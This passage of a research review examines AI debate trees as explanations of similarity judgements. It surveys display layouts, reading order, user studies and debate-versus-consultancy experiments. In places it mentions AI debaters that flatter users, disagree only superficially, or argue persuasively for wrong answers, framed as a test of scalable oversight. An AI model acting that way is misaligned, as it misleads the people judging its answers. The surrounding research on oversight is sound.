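In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) argue that different readings of a story can be equally valid. For the SemEval task, they wrote 31 personas, each instructing a language model to read as a particular kind of person. Eighteen were practitioners, such as a psychoanalyst and a postcolonial critic, and 13 were lay people, including a taxi driver and a sixteenth-century pirate. Each persona ran on three language models, and the 93 votes decided the answer. This tested voting rather than debate, because the personas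 never saw one another's reasons.

On the test triples, the full vote was right 70.25% of the time, and a selected group of eight personas was right 70.5% of the time. Variety seemed to help. On a separate set of 200 triples, the full vote scored 75.8%, while the best single persona, a tour guide, scored 67.7%. The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually than the lay personas, but their mistakes were more varied and they did slightly better as a group.

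For almost every one of those 200 triples, at least one persona chose the labelled answer. Part of this variety was random, so it does not by itself show that some reader will defend any answer. When the same persona judged the same triple ten times, it gave its most common answer only 82% of the time on average. Upravitelev and colleagues therefore took each persona's most common answer before measuring agreement. Alpha was 0.42 across all 93 combinations of persona and model, but 0.73 and 0.72 within two of the models and 0.49 within the third. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the models, and less from differences between the personas.

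The feminist literary critic was the least accurate persona, at 63.6%. Other practitioners' answers also matched the label less often when their output included the phrase "gender roles" (42%) than when it did not (66%). The phrase was rare, the correlation was weak, and the stories that prompted it may have been harder. Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that gender may have little bearing on the kind of similarity the labels record, or that the labels may leave out a valid reading. Their data cannot show which is right. An argument about gender in a debate tree could face the same uncertainty, since it might be accurate and important to some readers but lead them away from the labelled answer.

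### Judging without an answer key

A tree can show which respect decides a case, but measuring whether this helps the reader is much harder. Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing whether the AI's answer is right, but when annotators split two to one, a reader who sides with the minority may not be wrong. Researchers could use only triples on which nearly everyone agrees, but those are the cases where people least need an explanation. Forward simulation avoids the problem because it asks readers to predict the AI's answer, whether or not it is right.

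People may also be unable to say why they find two things alike. Beth Barnes described a similar difficulty in a comment on Bowman's *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes had run experiments in which people debated questions about a short story, shared some of the resulting debate trees, and concluded that debate would not work reliably for such questions. When the debaters argued about whether the text implied something it did not state, they didn't really know why they believed it did or didn't. Their views came partly from prior expectations about what the text might be saying and partly from its style and choice of words, and they could not always tell what in the text had persuaded them.

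This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the format was a debate tree and the subject was a story. But the account is short and informal, and it gives no figures. The debaters were also people, and the questions were about implied meaning, not similarity. An AI debater would easily produce reasons where a person couldn't. Those reasons might help readers put an impression into words, or they might replace it with something easier to argue about.

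Barnes raised another problem, which arises when the evidence is made up of many quotations that each prove little. An honest debater then has to argue that, say, ten quotations each give weak support and that they add up instead of repeating the same hint. The evidence that two stories are similar is often of this kind, with many small resemblances in tone, character and plot.

Bowman replied that debate clearly fails to reach the correct conclusion in some cases, and one open question was whether it fails gracefully, meaning that every debate ends in a correct answer or a draw. For a close triple, a draw might be the most informative result. The SemEval dataset cannot show how often people would choose a draw, because its annotators had to pick a story every time.

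## How are debate trees shown to people, and how do people read them?

The four-node tree about Anna's purse fits on one screen in any layout. For a 40-node tree, a designer has to decide what readers see first, what they must open themselves, and whether they can change anything. Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from human debates, simulations and other AI systems.

### Four layouts

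A node-and-link graph shows each argument as a box and each support or attack as a line. An indented list places each argument beneath the one it answers. A designer can also present the debate without the tree shape, as a transcript or as a prose summary like the one Tree-of-Debate generates.

| Layout | What readers can see directly | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Node-and-link graph | Which argument each one supports or attacks | Large trees need small text or scrolling in two directions |
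| Indented list | The same links, in a fixed reading order | A long branch can push the next main argument off the screen |
| Transcript | How the exchange unfolded | They must work out which earlier point each turn answers |
| Prose summary | The main reasons in connected sentences | They cannot see what the summary left out |

These drawbacks are inferences from how the layouts work. In the nearest direct test, Wang and colleagues compared graph and text versions of a single model's rationale. People found the graphs more demanding on verbal questions, and a debate tree with many replies could be even more demanding.

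Any of these layouts can include scores and a verdict. Without scores, a weak objection takes up as much space as a strong one and may look just as important. But readers may misread the scores, for example by taking a final strength of 0.70 to mean a 70% chance of being right. Placing the verdict at the top saves time for readers who only want the answer, but it may lead people to look for arguments that fit it.

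### One claim in ArgLLM-App

ArgLLM-App, a web application by Dejl and colleagues, shows each debate as a graph that users can edit. Users first choose the number of levels of arguments (one or two), the maximum number of supporters and attackers for each argument (up to four of each), and the rule that computes the strengths. They then type a yes-or-no claim into a chat box.

The application draws seven boxes for the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. One argument supports the claim and one attacks it, and each of those arguments has one supporting and one attacking argument of its own. A green line with a plus sign marks support, and a red line with a minus sign marks an attack. The boxes show the model's starting confidence in each argument, and the claim also has a final confidence. A small diagram in the corner shows the shape of the tree without the text.

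The colours show how an argument relates to the one directly above it, so they can mislead a reader who wants to know which side the argument is on. In the purse tree, the reply that the kind of object is a surface detail would be connected to the argument above it by a red line, although it helps the case for B. Colouring the boxes by side as well would save readers from counting the attacks between an argument and the claim.

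Users can challenge the result in three ways:

- They can move a slider to change the starting confidence in an argument.
- They can press an "Add" button on a box and write a new supporter or attacker for it.
- They can give new information in the chat, and the application turns it into supporters or attackers of the relevant arguments.

For example, a user could fill the gap in the purse tree by adding the argument that Alex searches too, which attacks the box about the bag and the search. If the new argument starts at 0.8, the final strength of B rises from 0.70 to 0.82 under DF-QuAD. Users can also upload a PDF, which the application includes in the prompts that generate the arguments.

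Editing a debate tree lets people apply their own weights to a similarity judgement, for example by counting objects more than endings. But they can also adjust the sliders until the tree gives the answer they prefer, and it then reflects their own opinion instead of explaining the AI's answer.

Dejl and colleagues limit generated trees to two levels "to avoid overloading the users". This limit is the designers' judgement, as they did not run a user study. Tree size still varies widely within it, since a two-level tree has seven boxes with one supporter and one attacker per argument but 73 with four of each. Users can also add arguments beyond the limit by hand. In the Ukraine example, a user is about to add a supporter at a third level.

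### Stepping through a debate

Readers can also see a debate one exchange at a time, without seeing the whole tree. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for debates about whether a classifier is biased against a person. In its example, the classifier may disadvantage African-Americans in parole decisions. The method compares how often African-Americans and others receive the favourable decision, first among the 10 people most similar to the person in question and then among the 100 most similar.

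These comparisons supply the arguments for and against bias. Other arguments challenge the evidence, for example because a group is too small or is almost entirely one race. In a dialogue, a proponent might say that the classifier disadvantages African-Americans among the 100 most similar people, and an opponent might reply that some of them do get parole.

Ayoobi and colleagues suggest presenting such a debate either all at once or step by step, in response to the user's prompts. In the step-by-step version, an AI agent would have to match each prompt to the right part of the argument graph and write a reply based on it. They left building this and running user studies to future work.

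A dialogue keeps each step short, but users have to know what to ask. Someone reading about Anna's purse might never ask who found the ring. Users may also ask about something the tree doesn't cover, such as the search. The agent can then admit that the tree has no answer, or it can invent one. An invented answer might be sensible, but it would have played no part in the verdict.

The graph in the same work simplifies the display in two other ways. The width of each line shows the strength of the argument it comes from, so readers can compare arguments without reading numbers. The graph also leaves out challenges with zero strength, which saves space, but a reader who had thought of one of those challenges would not learn that the system had assessed it.

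### People give short explanations

*Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (Scheffers, 2023), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, looked at which arguments people consider worth including in an explanation. The 127 participants explained scenarios built from formal arguments. Scheffers compared their explanations with ones derived from two definitions of relevance, under which an argument is relevant to another if, for example, it attacks or defends that argument.

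Participants preferred small explanations made of direct defenders. A direct defender of an argument attacks one of its attackers, as the reply about surface details does for the claim that B is closer. Scheffers cautions that the difficulty of the task may have affected the results. *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study* (2024), a related conference paper, describes a study in which participants selected arguments from a framework to explain another argument in it. The paper concludes that two formal definitions of relatedness, both based on paths of attacks, are cognitively plausible.

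This is evidence for keeping explanations short, but the participants were choosing what to put in an explanation, and people who receive one may want more, particularly if they disagree with the answer. The studies also used scenarios designed by humans rather than trees produced by AI debaters.

Direct defenders alone would also explain a similarity judgement poorly. The only direct defender in the purse tree is the reply about surface details, so the reader would not learn that somebody else returns the lost item. That reason is a supporter, and an explanation of why two things are alike usually needs at least one supporter.

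### What to read first

People who stop partway through a tree may form a different view from the one they would have reached at the end. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, studied this with simulated readers. They used 2,959 debates from Kialo, with 377,182 arguments in total, and went through each debate in seven orders. After each new argument, they computed the strengths using only the arguments read so far and compared them with the strengths in the full debate. The starting scores came from Kialo users' votes.

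Some of the reading orders were depth-first, meaning that one branch is followed to its end before the next is started. Breadth-first reading covers all the arguments at one level before going deeper. The order matters even in a tree of seven boxes like the one in ArgLLM-App. A depth-first reader who stops after four boxes may have seen the claim, its supporter and the two responses to that supporter, but nothing that attacks the claim directly. A breadth-first reader would have seen the claim, the main argument on each side and one response.

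Thieyre and colleagues were mainly interested in the central arguments (the claim and the level just below it). A breadth-first order that alternated between supporters and attackers, taking the highest-rated of each first, gave the lowest error for these arguments on all three measures and with all three rules for computing strength. In the median debate, this order ranked the central arguments correctly after covering 17% to 50% of the tree, depending on the rule.

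Reading the oldest arguments first gave a less balanced picture. This order's errors under DF-QuAD were largest after 11–12% of the debate, when 62% of the arguments it was adding were supporters, compared with 54% for the best order. Thieyre and colleagues suspect that people who start a debate tend to begin with arguments for their own side. An AI system that generates equal numbers of supporters and attackers would avoid this bias, though it could still display all of one side first.

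Depth-first orders did best when every argument in the debate counted equally. That order makes sense for readers who want to understand one dispute thoroughly, like whether the kind of lost object should matter. But readers need the main reasons on both sides before the details of any one reason to understand why B won.

Breadth-first reading works partly because an argument's influence usually fades with depth. Thieyre and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which each argument attacks the one before it and all start with a score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the second argument changes the first one's strength by 0.25, the third by 0.125 and the fourth by about 0.06. How quickly the influence fades depends on the starting scores. If all the arguments started at 0.9, the fourth would still change the first one's strength by about 0.66, so hiding lower levels is risky when a model gives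 its replies high starting scores.

The simulation shows how reading order affects a formula's output, but real readers may behave differently. They can forget the first argument by the time they reach the tenth, or make up their minds early and discount the rest. At least half of the Kialo arguments also had no votes, so those all started at 0.5 regardless of quality.

The layout influences the order in which people read the tree. An indented list with every branch open leads them to read from top to bottom, which is depth-first. If only the first level is open at the start, they will read the main arguments before any replies. A transcript of a single path is an extreme case of depth-first reading because it omits the other branches.

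### Summaries and memory

A summary seems an obvious way to help people with a tree that is too long to read. In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) tested whether summaries help people remember the arguments against their own view. In this preregistered experiment, 212 people with a strong opinion on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing a baby's sex read a page of debate on that topic. The page contained 18 short contributions written by people, which together made three arguments for and three against. The contributions were in a flat list without replies, so the page was not a debate tree or an exchange between debaters.

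Participants saw one of four versions of the page. One had no summary. The other three had a summary with two arguments from each side, plus one more from each side behind a "show more" button. The message encouraging people to use the summary was neutral in one version, tailored to the kind of persuasion that worked best on that person in another, and a persuasive message chosen at random in the third.

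Afterwards, participants saw ten arguments one at a time, six of them from the debate, and said whether each had appeared in it. Their accuracy on arguments that opposed their view did not differ significantly across the four versions (F(3, 208) = 0.65, p = 0.59). On average, they were right about 64% of those arguments and about 68% of the ones that agreed with them.

The sample size was chosen to detect a moderate effect, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Rieger and colleagues also point out that the task may have been too easy for a summary to help. There were only 18 contributions, they were well written, and people had no time limit. On average, people spent about three and a half minutes on the page. A summary might help more with a tree of 73 boxes, which would be much more demanding.

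Summaries may instead affect how long people spend on the page and how much they moderate their views. People who saw a summary with a neutral message spent an average of 198 seconds on the page, compared with 232 seconds for everyone else. People who saw any summary moderated their views by 0.9 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 points for those who saw none. Rieger and colleagues had not planned these observations and treat them as ideas for later experiments, not as findings.

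Participants were much better at recognising arguments that had appeared (82.5% correct) than at ruling out ones that had not (42.6%). If readers of debate trees make the same mistake, they may believe that the AI considered a resemblance it never mentioned. A summary could make this worse by sounding complete, or help by stating what the tree leaves out. The experiment did not test either effect.

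### How much of the process people want

Debate trees also record AI agents' work, and designers of other multi-agent systems face a similar choice about how much of their agents' work to show. In a qualitative study, Pareek, Govers and Kollerup observed people using five versions of a multi-agent interface that showed the agents' process in different ways. The tasks involved either finding information or reasoning logically.

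No single level of detail suited everyone. The right level depended on the task, the interface, people's expertise and how much they already trusted AI. Pareek and colleagues describe a tension between seeing the process, having enough information and the effort of taking it in. Similarly, *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier research which found that showing more details of what an AI agent did in a multi-step task could make its behaviour harder to understand.

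In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of early adopters who build multi-agent systems, one participant imagined showing the agents' interactions as a group chat or a flow diagram. Another valued step-by-step traces for jumping to the part of a conversation that needed checking. A developer looking for a fault may want to see every message, while someone comparing two stories probably wants far fewer.

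### A first screen for the purse tree

These results suggest a way to present a similarity judgement, although nobody appears to have tested it. The first screen would show the claim that B is closer, the strongest argument for it, the strongest argument against it and the best reply to that counterargument. In the lost purse example, these four items make up the whole tree. In a larger tree, the remaining arguments would stay hidden until the reader asked for them.

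The small size is inferred from the explanations people gave in Scheffers's study, and the supporter is an addition to what those participants preferred. Opening a larger tree level by level, with the two sides alternating, follows from the simulation by Thieyre and colleagues if people weigh arguments roughly as the formulas do. A reply that reverses the verdict would be an exception and should appear on the first screen, even if it is three levels down. Letting readers open more is consistent with Pareek and colleagues' finding that people's needs differ, but the tasks in that study did not include comparing stories.

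A summary could sit above the tree, with each sentence linked to the argument it came from. Readers could then check whether an objection was answered, which a paragraph alone does not allow. The experiment by Rieger and colleagues gives no reason to expect that readers would remember more. A useful experiment would test whether they find the deciding argument sooner and whether they notice when an objection is unanswered.

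## Do users find debate trees useful for comparing things?

No published study appears to have asked people whether they found an AI debate tree about a similarity judgement useful. This holds for stories, research papers, images, legal cases, patents and companies. For stories, the nearest work is the voting experiment by Upravitelev and colleagues, who left a comparison with debate to future work. They noted that, in earlier research, majority voting often achieved most of the accuracy gain associated with debate. But a vote count gives no reasons, so a debate could still be the better explanation even if it is no more accurate.

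Five other user studies tested something similar. In two, people rated text that an AI had written after a debate. In another two, they used a map of a debate or of several models' reasoning. In the fifth, they took part in the discussion themselves.

### Comparing research papers

The closest case is the evaluation of Tree-of-Debate, which compares two papers by having a persona argue for each. Kargupta and colleagues recruited five graduate students in language processing, data mining, electrical engineering and aerospace engineering, all with at least three years of research experience. The students put together 100 pairs of papers they knew well. In 45 pairs, the papers addressed roughly the same task with different methods, and in the other 55 they addressed different tasks for similar reasons.

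The students then rated paragraphs comparing the two papers in each pair, not the trees themselves. They rated paragraphs from Tree-of-Debate and from two methods that used the same language model without debate. One method compared the papers directly from their titles, abstracts and introductions. The other summarised each paper first and then compared the summaries. The students also rated paragraphs from two reduced versions of Tree-of-Debate. One merged the separate subtopics into a single debate, which removed the tree. The other kept the tree, but its personas relied on titles, abstracts and introductions instead of searching the full papers for evidence.

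There were three ratings:

- Breadth, from 0 (the paragraph misses several major points) to 4 (it is very comprehensive).
- Explanation, from 0 (it only lists points from each paper) to 4 (it explains the similarities and differences across all major points).
- Factuality, the share of sentences that are factual.

Kargupta and colleagues converted all three to a scale from 0 to 100. In each cell below, the first score is for papers with the same task and the second is for papers with different tasks.

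| System | Breadth | Explanation | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-Debate | 95 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 95 / 92 |
| Direct comparison | 91 / 87 | 76 / 70 | 94 / 93 |
| Summaries, then comparison | 86 / 87 | 72 / 79 | 94 / 95 |
| Tree-of-Debate without the tree | 80 / 81 | 68 / 72 | 90 / 90 |
| Tree-of-Debate without searching | 88 / 84 | 88 / 94 | 78 / 82 |

Tree-of-Debate's clearest gain was in explanation, where it scored about 95 across all pairs and the better rival scored about 76 (3.8 and 3.0 on the original scale). A 3 means the paragraph explains only a minority of its points. The students often remarked that the rivals' paragraphs listed many contributions as similarities or differences without saying why.

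The comparison of MEGClass and LOTClass shows how a list can go wrong. Both methods sort texts into categories and need only the category names to get started. One of the rival systems described MEGClass as needing some labelled data and LOTClass as innovative because it needs none. This turned a similarity into a difference, apparently because the two papers used different words. Kargupta and colleagues credit Tree-of-Debate with finding the similarity, but its paragraph corrects only part of the mistake. It begins with the limited labels that both methods use and later presents LOTClass's reliance on names alone as a contrast.

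A reduced version of Tree-of-Debate that couldn't search had the same parts of the papers to work from as its rivals, but it still scored much higher on explanation, so access to more text can't account for that gain. It may account for the gain in breadth, which disappeared without searching. The paragraphs from this version also contained far more errors, with about one sentence in five not factual. The students could spot these errors because they knew the papers. Readers who needed the comparison might not, and a good explanation could make an error more convincing to them.

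Removing the tree worsened the explanations even more, leaving them no better overall than the rivals'. Kargupta and colleagues think the personas struggled to distinguish the papers' contributions when a single debate covered them all. The result is good evidence that a tree helps an AI write a comparison, but not that a person would benefit from seeing the tree.

A debate tree can improve a system's speeches without listeners knowing that the tree exists. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that uses trees to prepare for a debate and keep track of it. When the researchers removed the tracking tree, TreeDebater lost track of points that had already come up, and its moves became less varied.

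The students also already understood both papers when they rated the quality of the text, so their ratings don't measure whether anyone learned how the papers differ. Tree-of-Debate still leaves the reader to decide which of two candidates is closer to a third.

### Credit reports on companies

Banks consider more than a company's accounts when they decide whether to lend to it. They may also look at how stable its management is or how much competition it faces. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI*, built two systems that write reports on this kind of evidence. In the first, a single model lists the favourable and unfavourable signs. In the second, two teams made up of six models in total debate in ten steps, which include opening cases, cross-examination, rebuttals and closing statements. Another model then writes a report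 that presents both sides' cases without picking a winner.

Five credit professionals rated both systems' reports on three South Korean companies, without being told which system had written which. The median ratings favoured debate on all four measures:

| Measure | Single model | Debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate explanation (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Practical applicability (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 0.002 |
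| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3 | 4 | 0.141 |
| Usability (0–100) | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0.018 |

The difference in trustworthiness was not statistically significant, but with only five professionals rating the reports, the study could have missed a real difference. The ratings may also have been less blind than intended. The debate system's output includes the full transcript, so anyone who saw it could have told which reports came from the same system.

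These are measures of perceived usefulness. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the reports led to better lending decisions, and they compared the debate reports only with reports that one model wrote in a single pass. That model took about 12 seconds per company, compared with 92 seconds for the debate. A single model given as much time as the debate took to criticise and revise its own work would have been a stronger baseline.

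The professionals did not rate the study's trees. Lee and colleagues had a language model turn each finished report into a tree of arguments, and two researchers then corrected the trees. The single model's reports covered seven to nine topics, all at one level. The debate reports covered six or seven topics and developed three to six of them through three levels of argument. The professionals may therefore have preferred fewer points argued more thoroughly.

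That preference might not carry over to similarity judgements. When two stories resemble each other in many small ways, a report that examines six resemblances closely could be less useful than one that mentions nine. Each credit report also assessed only one company, so nobody had to compare two.

### Maps of long debates

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Conch, a program for analysing competitive debates, on people who had a reason to study a debate's structure. Language models split the transcript into short blocks and identify the main clash points, the narrower disagreements within each one, and each side's views on them. The screen shows the debate as a spiral timeline, with curved lines connecting related blocks. The content is arranged in levels, as in a debate tree, but the screen doesn't show it as a tree, and the debaters are people rather than AI models.

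Chen and colleagues randomly divided 27 debaters and coaches, who had one to nine years of experience, into three groups with similar experience. All three groups analysed the same 66-minute debate, one with Conch, one with the video and one with the transcript. Their seven tasks included listing the clash points and summarising how each side's case developed. Afterwards, they answered a questionnaire about three kinds of mental load: the difficulty of the material itself, unhelpful effort caused by the way it was presented, and effort that helped them learn.

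| Average | Conch | Video | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 51.1 | 76.1 | 94.4 |
| Difficulty of the material | 3.67 | 3.26 | 3.96 |
| Unhelpful effort | 1.15 | 1.59 | 3.15 |
| Effort that helped learning | 7.03 | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Conch users were significantly faster than both the transcript readers and the video group, and reported more of the effort that helps learning. They reported less unhelpful effort than the transcript readers, but not significantly less than the video group (p = 0.755).

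Training offsets part of the time saved. Conch users had a 15-minute introduction and could then explore the program until they felt comfortable with it, and the times in the table don't seem to include this. Adding the introduction alone would cut their lead over the video group from 25 minutes to 10. That matters little for a coach who analyses debates every week, but somebody who wants one AI judgement explained may never use the display again.

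Chen and colleagues measured success by whether people finished the tasks, and all 27 did, so it is unclear whether Conch users' answers were as good as those of people who had watched or read the whole debate. Conch users also worked from a map that three debate experts had checked. A debate tree that an AI produces on request would not normally be checked this way.

The nine Conch users rated the program on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave it 6.3 for showing the structure and content of the debate, 6.3 for improving their understanding of the details, and 6.4 for wanting to use it again. These users liked Conch, but we can't tell whether they were more satisfied than the other groups, because nobody rated the video or the transcript on the same questions.

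A map is most likely to help when there is a lot to find. The Chinese debate in the experiment had 181 speaking turns, while the debate tree about Anna's purse has four nodes. Conch's results are therefore more relevant to a tree with 73 boxes than to the small trees that a simple similarity judgement might need. Even for large trees, the comparison is imperfect because Conch users wanted to understand the debate itself, while readers of an explanation want to understand the judgement.

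### A graph against an AI debate transcript

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a graph with a debate transcript written by AI models and tested what people had understood. Its system collects 12 independent answers to a question from four language models and breaks each into steps. It then merges steps that make the same point and counts how many answers include each one. The reader sees the best-supported line of reasoning for each of two answers, the majority answer and a minority one. The result is not a debate tree, because the models never see one another's work and so don't rebut it.

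Eighteen graduate students each looked at six questions about tax law, medicine or short narratives such as murder mysteries. They saw two questions in each of three formats:

- the graph
- a transcript of four models debating for three rounds
- the 12 answers in full, with a count of the votes

For each question, the students had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and the step where the other answers differed from it.

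| Result | Graph | Debate transcript | Answers and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| Median time in minutes | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Median effort (1–5) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The students understood the reasoning about equally well in all three formats. They found that the graph took significantly less effort than the full answers, and 14 of the 18 preferred it for future use. They were also faster with the graph than with the full answers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

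Most people preferred the graph even though they did not understand more with it. Saving effort is a real benefit, but the graph may have saved effort because it left out the models' full text and showed only two selected lines of reasoning. A few sentences of prose about the same two lines might have been just as easy to read, but the study did not include that format.

Shortening the text also changed its meaning slightly. The students compared a sample of the extracted steps with the passages they came from. In 64% of their judgements, the passage fully supported the step, in 32% it did so only partly, and in 3% not at all. A debate tree made by condensing a longer exchange could have the same problem, but one that uses the debaters' original arguments as its nodes would avoid it.

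Asking readers where two answers diverge would suit similarity judgements well. In the purse example, both debaters can accept that story A has a lost bag and that somebody returns the ring in story B. They disagree about which resemblance matters more. A reader who can identify that disagreement has understood something specific about the debate, which is more informative than a rating of how helpful it was. But the task would not show whether the reader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Parulekar and colleagues made sure the majority answer was wrong for half of their questions, but the comprehension questions were about the reasoning, not whether the answer was correct.

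### What people praised and complained about

In the fifth study, people took part in the argument. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a website where a user discusses a topic with two AI models while a third moderates. Another model updates a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and an argument map. The map lists claims with the reasons for each. The model isn't told to include objections, so the map can lack one of the main parts of a debate tree.

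Twelve people recruited online tried ArgsBase on topics of their choice. Suggested topics included whether AI should make medical decisions without human oversight. All 12 agreed that it was easy to use and helped them consider several perspectives, and 11 said they would like to use a system like it again. These are self-reports from a trial with no comparison group. Participants said they preferred some things about ArgsBase to single-model tools such as ChatGPT, but the study did not have them discuss the same topic with both.

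People liked similar things across the studies. ArgsBase participants valued being able to track the discussion, including what was still unresolved. Two world-champion debaters who tried Conch said it helped them see which arguments the teams introduced, dropped or changed, and a third said it made the main conflicts clear. This suggests that people want help following a disagreement. A debate tree could give them that help, but a list of open questions can give them some of it in much less space.

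Participants complained about the displays. Conch scored 5.1 out of 7 for how easy its design was to understand, but only 4.4 for how simple it was to use at different levels of debating experience. Participants found it hard to take in several unfamiliar charts at once, even though they all had experience of analysing debates. ArgsBase participants asked for a more intuitive argument map, and one found the rest of the side panel easier to understand than the map. That map was only a list, so the problem cannot have been an unfamiliar drawing, and people may also need help telling a claim from the reasons for it.

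One ArgsBase participant also complained that the AI models' responses sometimes seemed too closely aligned with the user's own views. Turkstra and colleagues suspect that the models may tailor their responses to please the user, or may disagree superficially to look like opponents. Either habit would spoil an explanation of a similarity judgement. For example, a debater for story A might object only that a ring is not a purse, and the tree would appear to have two sides without showing the reader the best case for A.

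Models can also agree too readily with each other. When Kargupta and colleagues removed the tree from Tree-of-Debate, its paragraph about two AI tutors stated that both research teams "eventually converge on a hybrid approach", although only the models' personas had done so.

Turkstra and colleagues also warn that ArgsBase may overwhelm people who want quick advice. They think it suits decisions that are high-stakes or depend on people's values. Most readers who wonder why an AI picked story B probably want a quick answer. A lawyer who asks an AI which earlier case is closest to a client's has much more reason to read the arguments on both sides.

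## Do people judge more accurately after reading an AI debate?

Researchers have run several larger experiments on whether a debate helps people find the right answer. All of them used transcripts, so they tested whether the debaters' arguments help readers, but not whether the same arguments would help more or less if laid out as a tree.

In each experiment, a human judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one without being told which an AI would have picked. A debate tree that explains an AI's judgement reveals the AI's choice, so the verdict itself could sway readers, even when it is wrong.

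### Debates about a hidden story

Arguments did not make judges more accurate in the first two experiments, which Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published in 2022. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* tested one turn of arguments, and a follow-up tested two turns on the same kind of question. People wrote the arguments, and the judges could skim the story within a time limit.

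In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates and hid the story from the judge completely. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. They could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the website highlighted genuine quotations. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to end the debate.

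Any information about a hidden story is likely to help the judge, so a fair test must compare debate with another method that also gives the judge information. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions, and the judge doesn't know which ones. The researchers meant this to represent a worst case of training an AI on human ratings, which can teach it to sound right whether or not it is.

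Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate may help because an opponent can quote that evidence.

When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 provided less evidence than the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and judges still chose the right one 87% of the time.

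Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

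Among these judges, those who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript. This is encouraging for debate trees, which would often reach the reader in finished form.

### Why the hidden text matters

Judges in these experiments needed facts from stories that only the debaters could read. Khan and colleagues cite earlier results in which people who could read the stories answered 89% of the hard questions correctly, and they expect a higher figure for the questions they selected. So the debates brought judges close to the accuracy they could have reached by reading the stories themselves.

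A reader comparing two short stories, as in the purse example, can read both. A debater can point out a resemblance the reader missed or argue that one resemblance matters more than another, but it has no hidden passage to reveal. The jump from 60% to 88% is therefore weak evidence of how much a debate would help this reader.

The negative results from 2022 fit this explanation, since those judges could see part of the story. But those debates were also shorter, so it is unclear which difference mattered. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence from Kenton and colleagues (2024). They used AI models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when the debaters had no extra information.

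Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct. Readers who have both stories in front of them can catch such an invention, but they can't look up whether the kind of lost object should matter.

Long documents are an intermediate case. A lawyer choosing between two earlier cases could read both judgments but may not have time, which puts them closer to a judge who cannot see the story. A debate should therefore help more with long research papers or legal cases than with plot summaries of four to eight sentences, though none of these experiments tested this.

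### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

The judges in the story experiments usually had no opinion beforehand. People comparing stories or papers often have one, and they may read a debate as support for what they already think. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones.

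The judges assessed claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Fact-checkers had compared the claims with scientific articles. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. In both conditions, the AI models had reference sources to cite and judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and a session took about 11 minutes.

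| Share of correct answers, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After the sessions, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Among sceptical judges, the difference was about 5 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.2). The final version of the paper adds human judges for climate claims, and Rahman and colleagues report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

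Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

### What a comparison with consultancy can show

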